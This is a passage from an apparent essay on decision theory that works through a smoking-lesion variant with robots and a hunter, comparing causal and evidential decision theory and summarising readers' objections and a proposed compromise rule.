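A smoke-lover that follows CDT has a credence of 0.5 that the hunter will destroy it. Smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining has one of −50, so the smoke-lover smokes.

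Whether a smoke-lover that follows EDT smokes depends on what the other robots do. If smoke-lovers always smoked and the others never did, smoking would prove that the robot was on the hunter's list. Smoking would be worth −90 and abstaining 0, so the robot would abstain. But if robots smoked only in occasional random experiments, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and the robot would smoke for the same reason as the causalist. The only stable outcome is in between, where smoking and abstaining are worth the same. This happens when smoking raises the probability of destruction by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. As one of Demski's readers worked out, smoke-lovers must then smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others. If the others smoke once in 1,000 occasions by accident, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times in 1,000. Nearly all smoke-lovers therefore miss out on the 10 from smoking,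 and abstaining doesn't save them, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover anyway.

Demski argues that updateless choice doesn't help, because the robots can't go back to a standpoint from which they knew less, or at least not to a useful one. They have observed nothing, and whatever policy a robot picks will reflect its utilities. One reader suggested that every robot could adopt CDT as its policy and give the new program access to its real utilities. If they all did this, the choice of policy wouldn't reveal which kind of robot had made it. But a robot that dislikes smoking would rather write "never smoke" into its program, which would reveal its kind. It thinks it may well be a smoke-lover, in which case a CDT program would smoke, and by the robot's actual utilities that would be a waste.

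### The same construction against CDT

Another reader replied with a case in which the robots are just as ignorant but CDT does worse. The robots now don't care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10, but will then fall terribly ill, which it values at −100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots value smoking at −100 whatever happens, and all robots value abstaining at 0.

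By the causal formula, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 to a smoke-lover, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke. Given that it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill, and smoking is worth about 10. It smokes, and it really does get 10. (This assumes that the robots rarely smoke by accident, or that smoke-lovers already smoke fairly often. If smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, smoking would reveal nothing and EDT would recommend abstaining too.)

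A defender of CDT answered by retelling the case with a magic sword. A good person who takes the sword will do heroic deeds, but an evil person who takes it will itch for the rest of her life. Half of all people are evil, and nobody knows which kind they are. Given what she knows, even a good person should surely leave the sword alone. If she felt warm at the thought of heroic deeds, that would be evidence that she is good, and she could take the sword, but the example rules out introspection. On this view, CDT gives the right advice, and the evidentialist robot benefits from information about itself that its choice reveals.

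The reader who devised the case thinks that both examples rest on an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used the utilities it would have in each case, both kinds of robot would make the same calculation, and their acts would not be evidence of which kind they are. In Demski's case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke under either theory. In the reply, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining 0, so every robot would abstain.

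The discussion also produced a compromise rule. For each act, the robot supposes that it does the act, updates its credences accordingly, and uses them to calculate how much better the act is than the alternative. In Demski's case, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and loses 10 by abstaining, so it smokes. But the rule fails in the reply. If p is the credence that the robot is a smoke-lover given that it abstains, abstaining gains 90 − 100p. When p is at most 0.5, abstaining gains at least 40, while smoking gains at most 10. One reader compared the rule to Wedgwood's theory in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, which stays as close as possible to CDT while handling Egan's counterexamples, such as the button that kills psychopaths.

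Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that the result may depend on the particular way they lack self-knowledge. The charge of inconsistency seems right, and it makes the case a poor argument for CDT. But it doesn't rescue the claim that every objection to EDT is really an objection to updating, because the fault lies in how the robots combine beliefs and utilities, and they have no observation to update on. The ordinary smoking lesion is also a counterexample to that claim if the lesion influences the agent's choice in a way she can't detect. An evidentialist then has to defend abstaining directly, as she defends taking one box when the box is opaque.
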